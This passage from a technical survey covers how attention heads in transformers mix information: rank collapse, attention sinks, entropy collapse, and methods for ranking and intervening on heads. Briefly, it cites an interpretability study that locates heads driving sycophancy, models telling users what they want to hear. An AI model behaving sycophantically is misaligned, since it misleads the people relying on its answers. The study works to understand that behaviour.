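$V$ has one row for each of the $n$ tokens, and the second term replaces every row with the average row. In an attention-only network, this distance shrinks exponentially with depth. The residual stream slows the process because each token adds the average to its own vector instead of replacing it. In the example, 0 and 8 would become 2 and 14, and the gap between them would fall only from 2 times their mean to 1.5 times. Barbero and colleagues note that full rank collapse really occurs only in linear systems, and language models are not linear.

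*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) uses "rank collapse" in a second sense, to mean that a row of attention weights becomes uniform. Attention in that single head is then as broad as possible, but the tokens' vectors may still differ.

Representational collapse depends on the length of the text rather than the depth of the network. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a text with the same text after repeating its last token. For example, one text might be a long run of ones ending in a single zero, and the other the same run ending in two zeros. If a head averages evenly over 100 tokens, zeros make up about 1% of the last token's mix in the first text and 2% in the second. Over 10,000 tokens, they make up only 0.01% and 0.02%. The last token's starting vector doesn't distinguish the texts either,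 because that token is a zero in both. Once the difference is smaller than the computer's numerical precision, the model has to predict the same next token for both texts. The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance.

In Gemma 7B, the difference fell close to machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed the collapse, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. In the same paper, Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, was asked for the last digit of a run of ones ending in zero, and it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did considerably better when asked for the first digit of a zero followed by ones.

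Over-squashing helps to explain that difference. It is a loss of sensitivity, where changing an input token barely changes the final vector at a later position. Information can move to a later position at any layer, or stay where it is. In a five-token text with three layers, the first token has 15 routes to the last position, the fourth token has three, and the fifth has one. Barbero and colleagues give a bound for a model with $H$ heads per layer:

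$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{routes } i \to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{(\ell,h)} + \frac{\delta}{H}\Big)$$

The left side measures how much token $j$'s final vector responds to a small change in token $i$'s starting vector. On the right, each step of a route contributes the attention weights summed over all the heads in that layer. The $\delta$ term represents the residual stream and is 1 if the step stays at the same token and 0 otherwise. $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. The derivation ignores how the change affects the attention weights.

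Networks that process graphs can also mix too little. Lee describes "under-reaching", where a network has too few layers for information to get from one node to another. In a transformer, a token can attend to any earlier token within one layer, so under-mixing must come mainly from the weights and values.

### Attention sinks as a brake

The bound suggests why a sink might be useful. BOS attends only to itself, so no route from a later token can pass through it, and any weight on BOS is unavailable to the other routes. Suppose a model has one head per layer and each head puts 0.8 of its weight on BOS. If a route moves between ordinary tokens in three successive layers, the product of its attention weights is then at most 0.2³ = 0.008. Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn sinks to control mixing in this way.

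They tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much every token's vector changed at each layer. Without BOS in the prompt, the vectors changed much more and the attention maps were smoother. They also gave the model addition problems of increasing length. The final vectors stayed further from their average with BOS than without it, and the gap grew as the prompts got longer.

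Removing BOS can also harm a model's predictions, however. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters, some of them with BOS fixed in the first position. In those models, leaving BOS out of the input cut the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model with such a high loss has lost much of its ability to predict text, so some of Gemma's extra sensitivity may reflect general damage.

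Training models on different context lengths avoids that problem. With the total amount of text held constant, models trained on 128 tokens at a time developed essentially no sinks, while models trained on longer contexts developed many, and all reached similar losses. The difference in sinks fits the argument, since longer contexts should require more protection, but it doesn't show what would happen to a long-context model without sinks.

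Larger models in the Llama 3.1 family also have more sinks. The share of heads that gave BOS an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Barbero and colleagues write that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to BOS, but the 78% in their table is a share of heads, not of total attention. If 78% of heads give BOS at least 0.8 of their weight, BOS receives at least 63% of all attention.

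*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) attributes concentration and collapse to the same mechanism. In nine GPT-2 and Pythia models, the average head's largest weight first exceeded 0.20 between 9% and 25% of the way through the layers, and the key vectors occupied few effective dimensions. Balasubramanian attributes both findings to a score that compares queries and keys without properly accounting for the length of the key vectors. If so, a sink could be a side effect of attention rather than a defence. But low-dimensional keys are not the same as identical token vectors, and the experiments on the cause used recurrent models, so they don't rule out a protective role for sinks in transformers.

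### The right amount of mixing changes with depth

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* divides a model's layers into three phases, which it calls Mix-Compress-Refine. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention is broad and tokens gather context. From there to about 85%, attention sinks largely halt the mixing. In the remaining layers, many heads attend to the current token, the previous token or a few specific positions. The first phase lasts only one layer in some models. Models without rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, return to broader mixing near the end.

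The middle phase begins when the vector for BOS becomes hundreds or thousands of times as long as those of other tokens. The paper tested whether this causes the sinks by stopping the first layer's feed-forward network in LLaMA3 8B from adding anything to BOS. The BOS vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the share of heads with a sink, normally 85–100% in the affected layers, fell to zero at every depth. This shows that the lengthening of the BOS vector produces the sinks in that model, but not that the heads would otherwise have mixed more than their functions required.

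The ablation also removed the "compression" that gives the middle phase its name. Compression means that nearly all the variation in the matrix of token vectors lies along one direction. Rank collapse can cause this, but so can a single very long vector. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the BOS vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. BOS then accounts for 99.9% of the matrix's total squared length, even if the other 999 vectors are quite different from one another. A researcher who finds a nearly rank-one matrix should therefore check the tokens without BOS before concluding that the network over-mixes.

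Because of these phases, a single limit on breadth is unlikely to suit the whole model. A head with a normalised entropy of 0.7 would be ordinary in the first layers but unusual in the middle ones. The best depth also depends on the task. In the paper's tests on tasks such as classification and retrieval, vectors from the middle layers did 10–20% better than those from early and late layers, but next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. The halt in mixing may therefore suit some uses of the model better than others.

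### Why a fault in the network doesn't identify a head

Even if a network over-mixes, the theory doesn't show that its broadest heads are responsible. The over-squashing bound first adds the weights of all heads in a layer, so two heads that each put 0.3 on a token give the same bound as one head with 0.6 and another with zero. The bound limits the heads' combined effect but can't identify which ones are responsible. It also leaves out how the heads' value vectors differ, so a broad head that writes almost nothing counts as much as one that writes a lot.

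A successful correction doesn't prove that the treated head was over-mixing either. Moving weight to BOS in almost any head would reduce the network's total mixing. An improvement would therefore show that the network benefited from less mixing, but the treated head may have been doing its job.

The link also fails in the other direction, since a head can write a great deal into every token without making the tokens more alike. If a head adds 10 to tokens with values 1 and 5, they become 11 and 15, and the gap is still 4. Fesser and colleagues prove a more general version for heads that put nearly all their weight on one sink. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the average squared distance of the tokens from their mean, $v_s$ is the sink's value vector and $\operatorname{Var}(A_s)$ is the variance of the tokens' weights on the sink, then

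$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{after}} \le \mathcal{V}_{\text{before}} + 2\|v_s\|\sqrt{\mathcal{V}_{\text{before}}\operatorname{Var}(A_s)} + \|v_s\|^2\operatorname{Var}(A_s) + O(\varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most weight that any token puts on tokens other than the sink. When every token puts the same weight on the sink, the variance terms disappear and the spread of the tokens stays almost the same, or exactly the same if the sink is perfect.

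Adding the same large update to every token doesn't change the distances between them, but it can make them point in nearly the same direction. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but after a head adds (10, 0) to both, their cosine similarity is 0.995. Layer normalisation then rescales each vector by its overall size, so later layers may receive a smaller difference than before. Whether the shared update does any harm depends on whether those layers can still use the remaining difference.

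Fesser and colleagues also found that suppressing one kind of sink can increase another. In an image model, adding gates that could switch off attention output reduced empty sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, but increased sinks that broadcast a shared update from 0.09 to 3.80. A separate change that reduced broadcast sinks lowered classification accuracy from 60.2% to 54.9%. Language models may behave differently, but the result shows that heads can take over one another's functions when a model is trained with a changed architecture, whether the change is made before training or partway through.

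### Narrow heads and unstable training

Training stability can be used to judge when attention is too narrow. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) observed that the average entropy of attention often fell sharply when training became unstable, which they called entropy collapse.

To test whether low entropy could cause the instability, they reduced the attention temperature of an image model to a tenth of its normal value during training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy in the first layer dropped close to zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, but it ended with lower accuracy than a model trained at the normal temperature.

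Zhai and colleagues also proved how low entropy can go when attention scores grow. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$H_{\min} = \ln\big(1+(T-1)b\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,b}{1+(T-1)b}, \qquad b = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$$

where $\sigma$ combines the strength of the head's query and key matrices with the size of its inputs. With 1,000 tokens, the minimum is 6.91 nats at $\sigma = 1$, almost perfectly even attention, but only 0.48 nats at $\sigma = 10$. Large weights don't force a head to be narrow, but they permit it. Zhai and colleagues therefore rescaled the weight matrices so that their strength depended on a single learned number. On an image task where seven of eight training settings had failed, all eight then succeeded.

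*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) links rank collapse and entropy collapse to the size of a network's initial query and key weights. Below a threshold, the network undergoes rank collapse, in which attention is so even that tokens become alike. Residual connections can prevent this, but they don't help with entropy collapse, which occurs above the threshold. There, each token attends to only a few others, determined by the random initial weights. This is a problem because attention narrows before the model has learned which tokens are relevant.

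That makes low entropy a poor reason to intervene in a trained head. A head that attends to the previous token is as narrow as one that collapsed at the start of training, but it has learned which token to attend to. Low entropy doesn't necessarily limit quality during training either. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes a modified transformer that outperformed the ordinary version even though some of its layers kept the same low entropy.

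High entropy can accompany poor results too. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs*, call it "entropic overload" when too many of a model's heads are broad. They wanted language models that could run on encrypted data, where nonlinear operations are slow. They therefore removed some of these operations from small GPT-2 models and trained the models on computer code. In the unmodified model, about 90% of heads had entropies between a quarter and three quarters of the highest value observed.

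| Model | Heads in the top quarter of the entropy range | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 (GELU activation) | – | 2.69 |
| No layer normalisation, ReLU activation | 23% | 2.94 |
| No layer normalisation, GELU activation | 58% | 3.20 |
| No layer normalisation or feed-forward activation | 45% | training failed |

The second and third models differ only in their activation function, the nonlinear step in the feed-forward network, and the one with more broad heads did worse. In the model that failed, 33% of heads were in the bottom quarter, many of them close to zero, so it had too many broad heads in early layers and too many narrow ones in deep layers. Jha and Reagen hypothesise that broad heads do harm, but the activation function could have worsened both entropy and perplexity without one causing the other. Another model, which kept layer normalisation but had no activation function,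 had the worst perplexity of those that trained successfully, at 3.38, yet they don't list it among the cases of severe overload. They also point out that healthy models have some broad heads, so penalising every broad head would be a mistake.

### What the head is for

A head that retrieves a name from earlier in the text should put its weight on one token, while a head that averages the whole text should spread its weight evenly. If both have a normalised entropy of 0.5, the first mixes too much and the second too little. In real heads, the right amount of mixing may change from token to token. In the trigger task in Ran-Milo's proof, one head must spread its weight as broadly as possible at the trigger to average everything, and put its weight on BOS at all other positions to write nothing.

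This standard fits the definition of over-mixing exactly, but it requires knowing the head's function independently of its attention map. Researchers often infer the function from the map itself. They then classify a head that attends evenly to 40 tokens as an averaging head, which makes its breadth correct by definition. To detect a fault, they need another way to establish what the head should do, such as an artificial task with a known solution or evidence of which tokens the correct answer requires.

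Judging a head by the model's accuracy on a task avoids this circularity, because an engineer can narrow or broaden the head's attention and check whether the model gets more answers right without knowing what the head does. This is the most useful standard for someone who only wants a better model. But each result applies only to one change, at one strength, on one set of examples, and a gain can't show that the head itself was the problem.

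### A head that is idle on some texts

In Llama 2-7B, head 26 in layer 16 puts most of its attention on a sink token when reading Wikipedia text, but not when reading code. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) calls the head dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code. According to *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), setting the output of a head like this to zero doesn't change the loss on text where the head is dormant.

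The head's heavy attention to BOS limits mixing, so it isn't a fault by the standard of network health. Its low transfer on Wikipedia text is also right by the standard of function, provided the head has nothing to contribute there. Averaging the head's entropy over both kinds of text would give a moderate value that might not describe its behavior on either.

The accuracy test that Han and colleagues use in ZeroTuning would not reliably show whether this head is idle or active. On Wikipedia text, the head is idle and already attends mostly to a sink, so increasing its attention to the first token would change little. On code, the head is active, so the same increase would suppress its work and probably lower accuracy. Han and colleagues would label both results "down-effective".

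Idle heads may also be a sign of waste. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes "head collapse", in which a few heads become dominant early in training and receive most of the later updates, while many others contribute little. It argues that such a model uses far fewer parameters than it has. On this view, a head that is always idle transfers too little information, whereas Barbero and colleagues would expect a large model to need many inactive heads. Testing heads on varied texts can at least separate those that never contribute from those that contribute only on certain inputs. Attention weights aren't enough for this, so *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* also scores heads by their value vectors and outputs. It proposes silencing all the apparently inactive heads together, which should barely change benchmark scores if they really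 are inactive.

### A broad head in the first layer

In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) found four heads whose entropy stayed above 0.5 on all 11 tasks, three in layer 1 and one in layer 2. The entropy of three other heads, in layers 4, 25 and 28, stayed below 0.06.

On sample questions from two mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark, the four early heads gave the top half of their attention to tokens directly relevant to the reasoning. The narrow heads attended mostly to nearby tokens. Broad attention is also normal at this depth. A rule that sharpened the broadest heads would select the four early ones, although neither what they appear to do nor the network's health is a reason to narrow them.

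However, the evidence for what these heads do comes from inspecting attention maps. The maps show which tokens the heads draw on, but not whether fewer would have worked as well. Testing that would require changing how broadly the heads attend and measuring the effect on the model's answers.

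## Ways of sorting heads into classes

Attention heads differ so much in how broadly they attend that they look easy to sort. *What Does BERT Look At?* averaged the attention entropy of each of BERT-base's 144 heads over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The broadest heads were especially common in the lower layers. They typically gave no single word more than 10% of their attention, so their output was roughly an unordered average of the passage. Among the sharper heads, four put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token.

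A label such as "over-mixing" implies that the head ought to mix less. Researchers have sorted heads by measured breadth, by how accuracy responds to a small change, by what happens without the head's normal output, and by a parameter learned for each head. These methods often put the same head in different classes.

### Ranking heads by breadth

To rank heads by breadth, an engineer runs the model on sample texts, calculates the entropy or effective number of every attention row, and averages the results for each head. The engineer then selects the heads above a threshold or a fixed share from the top of the ranking. This method doesn't require correct answers for the texts. Each run measures every head, so 500 texts take 500 runs whether the model has 144 heads or 1,024.

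Fast implementations of attention don't store the weights, so the engineer has to switch to a slower one that does. On long texts, many weights also round to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026), a method for removing heads from a model, avoids this by adding a tiny constant to every weight.

The typical error, apart from mistaking an attention sink for sharp focus, is to treat an extreme value as a fault. Ranking heads by how much they mix always produces a top 10%, even in a model where no head mixes too much.

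### Nudging one head at a time

The second method needs questions with known answers. The engineer measures the model's accuracy on them, changes one head slightly, measures accuracy again, and restores the head before changing the next. Han and colleagues used this method to find their up-effective and down-effective heads, multiplying the first token's attention by 1.5 in each head. With 500 questions and 1,024 heads, this takes 512,000 runs, plus 500 for the unchanged model.

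Unlike a breadth ranking, this test has a direction: it shows whether more or less of something helps. But the same nudge is much stronger in some heads than in others. If the sink's share is $s$, multiplying it by 1.5 and rescaling the row leaves the other tokens with this fraction of their former weight:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5\,s}$$

The nudge reduces the weight on content tokens by 31% in a head with 90% of its attention on the sink, but by only 2.4% in a head with 5% on the sink. A very broad head that hardly uses the sink may therefore fail to respond simply because the nudge barely changed its attention.

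Ties are another problem. With 500 questions, accuracy can only move in steps of 0.2 percentage points, and every head that changes no answers scores zero. Chance can also decide the class of a head that changes only a few answers.

### Removing or replacing a head's output

Ablation removes a head's output and measures how much worse the model gets. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two versions. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which can give later layers vectors unlike any they normally receive. Mean ablation reduces that risk by substituting the head's average output over a dataset.

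Activation patching uses a pair of prompts with different correct answers. The engineer runs the model on both, copies one head's output from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second answer moves towards the first. The pairs take some care to construct, since the prompts should match in length and differ only in the detail that changes the correct answer.

Both methods need a separate evaluation for every head. A common shortcut multiplies each head's output by a number $m_h$, which is 1 in the normal model, and calculates how sensitive the loss $L$ is to that number:

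$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h}\right|$$

One forward and one backward pass per example give this score for all heads. It is only an estimate, because it extrapolates from the effect of a tiny change to the effect of removing a head completely. Because the score is an absolute value, a harmful head scores the same as an equally helpful one.

Redundancy causes the best-known error. Suppose two heads copy the same name and either one is enough. Removing one has no effect, so each looks unimportant, but removing both ruins the answer. Kadem and Zheng also point out that later parts of the model can compensate for a missing head. An importance ranking can therefore become outdated as soon as someone uses it to remove a head. Guo and Sheridan found that removing one head from BERT changed the gradients in other layers, so their method recalculates every score after each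 removal, which requires another round of backward passes.

A more basic limitation for the study of mixing is that ablation shows whether the model's performance depends on a head, but not whether the head draws on the right number of tokens. Even an essential head may draw on too many.

### Learning a number for each head

Training can also do the sorting. The engineer attaches an adjustable number to each head, trains it along with the rest of the model or on its own, and sorts the heads by the final values. Kadem and Zheng describe a version by Voita and colleagues from 2019, in which each head has a mask that training can switch on or off, with a penalty that encourages the model to use fewer heads. A simple form of the objective is

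$$\min_m \; L(m) + \lambda \sum_h m_h$$

where $m_h$ is 1 if the head stays and 0 if it goes. This takes one training run instead of one evaluation per head, but it needs training data and enough memory for gradients.

The penalty $\lambda$ determines how many heads survive, so the engineer partly chooses the size of the "important" class. If two heads are interchangeable, the penalty favours keeping only one, and which one survives may be random. If the other weights train at the same time, they adapt to the masks, and the final mask values describe the retrained model rather than the original.

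A mask only measures whether a head is worth keeping. A learned attention temperature would be a more direct measure of whether the head attends too broadly or too narrowly, because a value below 1 would mean that training reduced the loss by sharpening the head. In a head with a strong sink, however, sharpening can also move more weight to the sink, so a value below 1 could mean that the head needed to transfer less information.

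### Breadth and importance

Experiments that remove heads show how well the breadth of a head's attention predicts its importance. *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) removed heads from BERT-base in several orders and averaged the model's scores over eight language tasks. With all its heads, the model averaged 86.80.

| Share of heads removed | Random order | Narrowest first | Least important first, by gradient | Combined score |
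|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

If breadth were unrelated to importance, removing the narrowest heads first should have done about as well as removing heads at random. With 30% of heads removed, it did six points worse, which suggests that narrow heads were more useful on average. With 10% removed, it did slightly better than random, perhaps because many of the narrowest heads attended mostly to a separator token. Choosing heads by gradient score worked better at both levels.

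Choi and colleagues argue that the gradient score alone isn't enough, since a sharp head and a diffuse one can get similar scores if their outputs are similar. Their combined score, which favours keeping narrow heads, did best at all three levels of removal. But they tuned the balance between breadth and importance for each task and level, so some of its advantage may come from the tuning.

Guo and Sheridan also found that removing heads by a gradient ranking preserved more accuracy than removing them by an entropy ranking, in BERT and three related models. In BERT, their method kept 90.1% accuracy with about a fifth of the heads, compared with 96.8% for the full model. But they recalculated the gradient scores after every removal and the entropies only once, so the difference between the rankings could come partly from the updating. They also don't make clear whether the entropy ranking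 removed broad or narrow heads first.

An average over many heads is a poor guide to any one of them. Gupta and colleagues compared two equally narrow first-layer heads in TabPFN, a model for tabular data. Removing one changed the model's predictions, while removing the other made almost no difference. The same was true on a second synthetic task with 50 input features instead of three, where removing the important head shifted predictions by 0.066 standard deviations.

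*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports an even clearer case of measures missing an influential head, in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Ablation identified head 7 in layer 30 as influential, but the head did not stand out on any of six other measures, including entropy (a measure of attention breadth), attention distance, and output size.

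The breadth of attention at one step can also differ from how broadly the whole model uses its input. In *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026), language models read letters one at a time and were asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The last few letters had by far the most influence when the models answered directly, but all positions had almost equal influence when they first reasoned in writing. In both cases, the attention of selected heads when answering stayed on the first and last letters. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models had gone back over the letters and written down counts, then attended to those counts when answering. Ranking heads by their attention to the letters at the final step would have missed most of this change.

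### Agreement between rankings

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested a structural ranking of heads against interventions. They trained models with 1,024 heads to predict the next step of simple formal proofs. For each of nine tasks, they extracted a "circuit", a small set of components that is enough to preserve the model's answers, and picked the ten heads with the most connections in it. They also intervened on every head, one at a time, and listed the 100 with the largest effect on the loss.

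| Intervention | Ordinary model: picks among the top 100 | Model with 75% of weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 31 of 90 | 46 of 90 |
| Patching from another prompt | 32 of 90 | 39 of 90 |

Random picks would have matched 8.79 times on average (90 × 100/1,024). The structural ranking matched 3.5 to 5 times as often, but in three of the four comparisons more than half of its picks fell outside the top tenth of heads by measured effect. The chance figure may also be too low, because the chosen heads were concentrated in particular layers. If those layers had a larger share of influential heads than others, random picks within them would have matched more than 8.79 times.

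These results show that a plausible ranking can be informative and still be wrong about most of the heads it selects. The connection count doesn't measure breadth, so an entropy ranking could do better or worse.

Sheng and Fu's work also shows how much tie-breaking can affect a ranking of heads. When they compared the two models' top-ten lists on problems both had solved, the overlap was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. But many heads had equal scores, and the procedure had ranked tied heads in the order it listed them. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. Nudge tests can have the same problem, since many heads can show an accuracy change of exactly zero.

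Even two causal methods can give different results for the same head. In TabPFN, Gupta and colleagues found that patching in the normal output of one head in layer 13 moved a corrupted prediction 0.228 standard deviations towards the correct one. No other head moved it further. But removing that head from the normal model shifted predictions by only 0.015, a fifth of the largest ablation effect. The head's output could therefore supply the missing information, even though the model hardly depended on that head.

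The best criterion may also depend on the kind of answer. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) removed six heads at a time from a classifier, selecting them by the size of their contribution, by how far it pushed towards an answer, or by both combined. The combined score identified the most damaging set among heads associated with correct positive answers, while the push alone identified it among those associated with correct negative answers. All the losses were small, at most 0.015 on the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

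### Stable patterns and changing labels

Some properties of a head persist across inputs. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Organized Attention* (Fasina, Pohle and colleagues, 2025) scored every head of a language model and an image model on six batches of data, and listed the top and bottom 10% for each batch. In both the top and bottom groups, the three most frequent heads appeared in all six batches.

To compute their "$l_1$ entropy" score, Fasina and colleagues rearrange the attention map so that similar rows and columns lie together, then add up how sharply the values change across the map. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure how widely a head spreads its attention. Their result therefore shows that certain extreme features of attention patterns are stable, but the most and least spread heads may or may not stay the same. Ballout (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, measured attention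 entropy in a 12-layer language model adapted to non-language tasks. Layers 6 and 10 had some of the lowest averages on both short and longer sequences, but a layer's average can stay the same even if the ranking of its heads changes.

Labels based on the effect of an intervention are less stable. Han and colleagues found more up-effective heads on SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and more down-effective heads on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. In *Gotta Catch them all*, 26 of the 96 heads tested were selective for the same type of sycophancy, meaning that removing them disrupted it at least 1.5 times as much as the other two types. No head was selective for either of those two. In TabPFN, a head in layer 16 had the largest ablation effect on the 50-feature task, at 0.074 standard deviations, but an effect of no more than about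 0.016 on the three-feature task.

These findings are compatible because a head can distribute its attention in much the same way on two tasks when only one of them depends on its output. A stable measurement of breadth shows that the measurement is reliable, but the head may still need a different label for each task. Fasina and colleagues also drew all the batches for each model from a single dataset, so their test couldn't have revealed a head like the one in Llama 2-7B that is idle on encyclopedia text and active on code.

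Stability can also mean that a head stays similar when the model is retrained. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared heads across retrained copies of the same model and measured how much perplexity rose after removing each one. Within layers, the correlations between stability and the rise in perplexity were small and noisy but mostly negative, so heads that varied more between copies tended to matter slightly more, especially in later layers. Choosing only the heads that look the same in every copy could therefore leave out important ones.

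### Six heads sorted four ways

The following six heads are invented examples. Each attends to BOS and 100 other tokens. The nudge multiplies the attention on BOS by 1.5, and accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Head | Sink share | Effective number, whole row | Effective number without the sink | Change after nudge | Change after removal | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.2 | 40 | +0.6 | −1.2 | keep |
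| B | 0.05 | 39.9 | 40 | 0.0 | −3.0 | keep |
| C | 0.05 | 1.3 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −4.0 | keep |
| D | 0.50 | 3.9 | 40 | +0.8 | +0.5 | drop |
| E | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | drop |
| F | 0.10 | 12.9 | 12 | −0.2 | 0.0 | keep |

An engineer looking for over-mixing heads by whole-row breadth would choose B and F, while one using the nudge would choose A and D, the two up-effective heads. Measuring breadth without the sink brings the two choices closer together, because A, B and D then tie as the broadest heads.

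B is still missing from the nudge list, but the nudge hardly tested it, because it removed only 2.4% of the weight on B's content tokens. The model clearly needs B, but only changing B's breadth could show whether it would work better with 20 tokens than with 40.

Heads A and D respond similarly to the nudge, but removing A makes the model worse, while removing D makes it better. A seems useful but too strong, while D may hurt performance on this task at any strength. An importance ranking would put A among the heads to protect, even though A is also a candidate for correction.

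E and F show the opposite problem. Removing either one changes nothing, because E is idle and a seventh head, not in the table, does the same job as F. The learned mask separates them only because training happened to keep F and drop the seventh head. Another training run could have dropped F instead.

### What a defensible label needs

A label needs a stated function specific enough that evidence could contradict it. In *HeadVis*, which describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic for inspecting attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspected that one head in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 picks out the item that doesn't belong to a set. They tested this with 185 generated sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than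 to any of the others. This function implies how broad the head's attention should be. It should concentrate on one city, and spreading over all five would be too broad.

The same example shows why a label should specify the inputs it covers. In ordinary text, the head's behaviour was much harder to interpret, and Luger and colleagues think they have identified only part of what it does. Another head in the model performs three unrelated tasks. It links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of a long word, and links each line break to an earlier one. The right amount of mixing may differ between these tasks.

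A proposed function should also explain the head's attention better than a simple rule. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, the best head for linking words such as "the" to their nouns was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always choosing the next word. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the next-word rule 70.2%, so that result isn't evidence that the head has a grammatical function.

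Breadth should leave out the sink, with the sink's share alongside, so that a head like A in the table doesn't look narrow.

Finally, the label needs a causal test that changes the quantity it names. A test of whether a head is too broad should narrow its attention over the content tokens while keeping the sink's share and the size of the output about the same. A test of whether it transfers too much should shrink the output and leave the relative weights unchanged. The test examples must also be separate from those used to choose the head, because some of the best-scoring heads in a large search will have scored well by chance. Xue and colleagues chose their letter-sensitive heads on one set of conversations and measured attention on another.

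## What each intervention changes inside a head

Few of the interventions engineers use on a head change only its breadth. Lowering the attention temperature narrows a head, but it usually also makes a head with a strong sink write less to the residual stream. Scaling the attention on the sink doesn't change how the head divides its attention among the content tokens, although Han and colleagues describe it as flattening or sharpening.

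The running example is a film review from their appendix that calls a film "hardly a masterpiece" but credits it with introducing viewers to "a good charitable enterprise". Suppose one head puts 0.6 of its attention weight on BOS as a sink, 0.3 on "hardly" and 0.1 on "good". These weights are invented.

### Raising or lowering the temperature

The attention temperature $\tau$ divides every score before the softmax, and $\tau = 1$ is the unmodified head:

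$$\alpha_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}$$

Differentiating shows which tokens gain weight as the temperature rises. With $\bar s = \sum_k \alpha_k s_k$ as the weighted average score,

$$\frac{d\alpha_i}{d\tau} = \frac{\alpha_i(\bar s - s_i)}{\tau^2}$$

Tokens that score above the average lose weight, and tokens that score below it gain. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, derive the effect on entropy from this. The logarithm of each weight is $s_i/\tau - \ln Z$, so the entropy of the row is $H = \ln Z - \bar s/\tau$. The derivative of $\ln Z$ is $-\bar s/\tau^2$, which cancels the term that comes from differentiating $1/\tau$. Only the change in the average score remains, and it equals minus the variance of the scores divided by $\tau^2$:

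$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\frac{d\bar s}{d\tau} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_\alpha(s)}{\tau^3}$$

Because a variance is never negative, raising the temperature never lowers entropy, and it increases entropy unless all the scores are equal. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) already proved that the effect has this direction, and *Jeva* (2026) derives the same formula. The formula also holds for the content tokens alone, because their shares of the remaining weight are a softmax of their scores.

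In the film review, setting the score of "good" to 0 puts "hardly" at 1.10 and BOS at 1.79. The attention-weighted variance of these scores is 0.315, so raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 should increase entropy by about 0.03 nats. The exact increase is 0.028.

Temperature raises the ratio between any two weights to the power $1/\tau$. Halving the temperature squares the 3:1 ratio between "hardly" and "good" to 9:1. But the sink, BOS, is in the same softmax and has the highest score, so its share rises from 0.60 to 0.78, and the combined share of the two words drops from 0.40 to 0.22. The head now draws on fewer words and passes on less from them.

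The side effect can be much larger in a long text. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on BOS and spreads the other 10% evenly over 1,000 content tokens. Doubling the temperature cuts the share of BOS to 9%, so the weight on content tokens rises from 10% to 91%. The spread among the content tokens doesn't change, because it was already even. An engineer who meant to broaden this head would instead have activated a head that was nearly idle. The same temperature would have a much smaller effect in a short text, and some methods for long contexts vary the temperature with length.

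Zare Zade and colleagues raised the temperature in every head of a language model that had memorised facts about fictitious authors. As the temperature increased, the model's loss rose much more steeply on the words that carried those facts than on function words such as "is" and "the". They conclude that factual recall depends on precise attention. That is plausible, but the higher temperature must also have drawn weight away from strong sinks. Many heads were therefore probably passing on more content as well as attending more broadly, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

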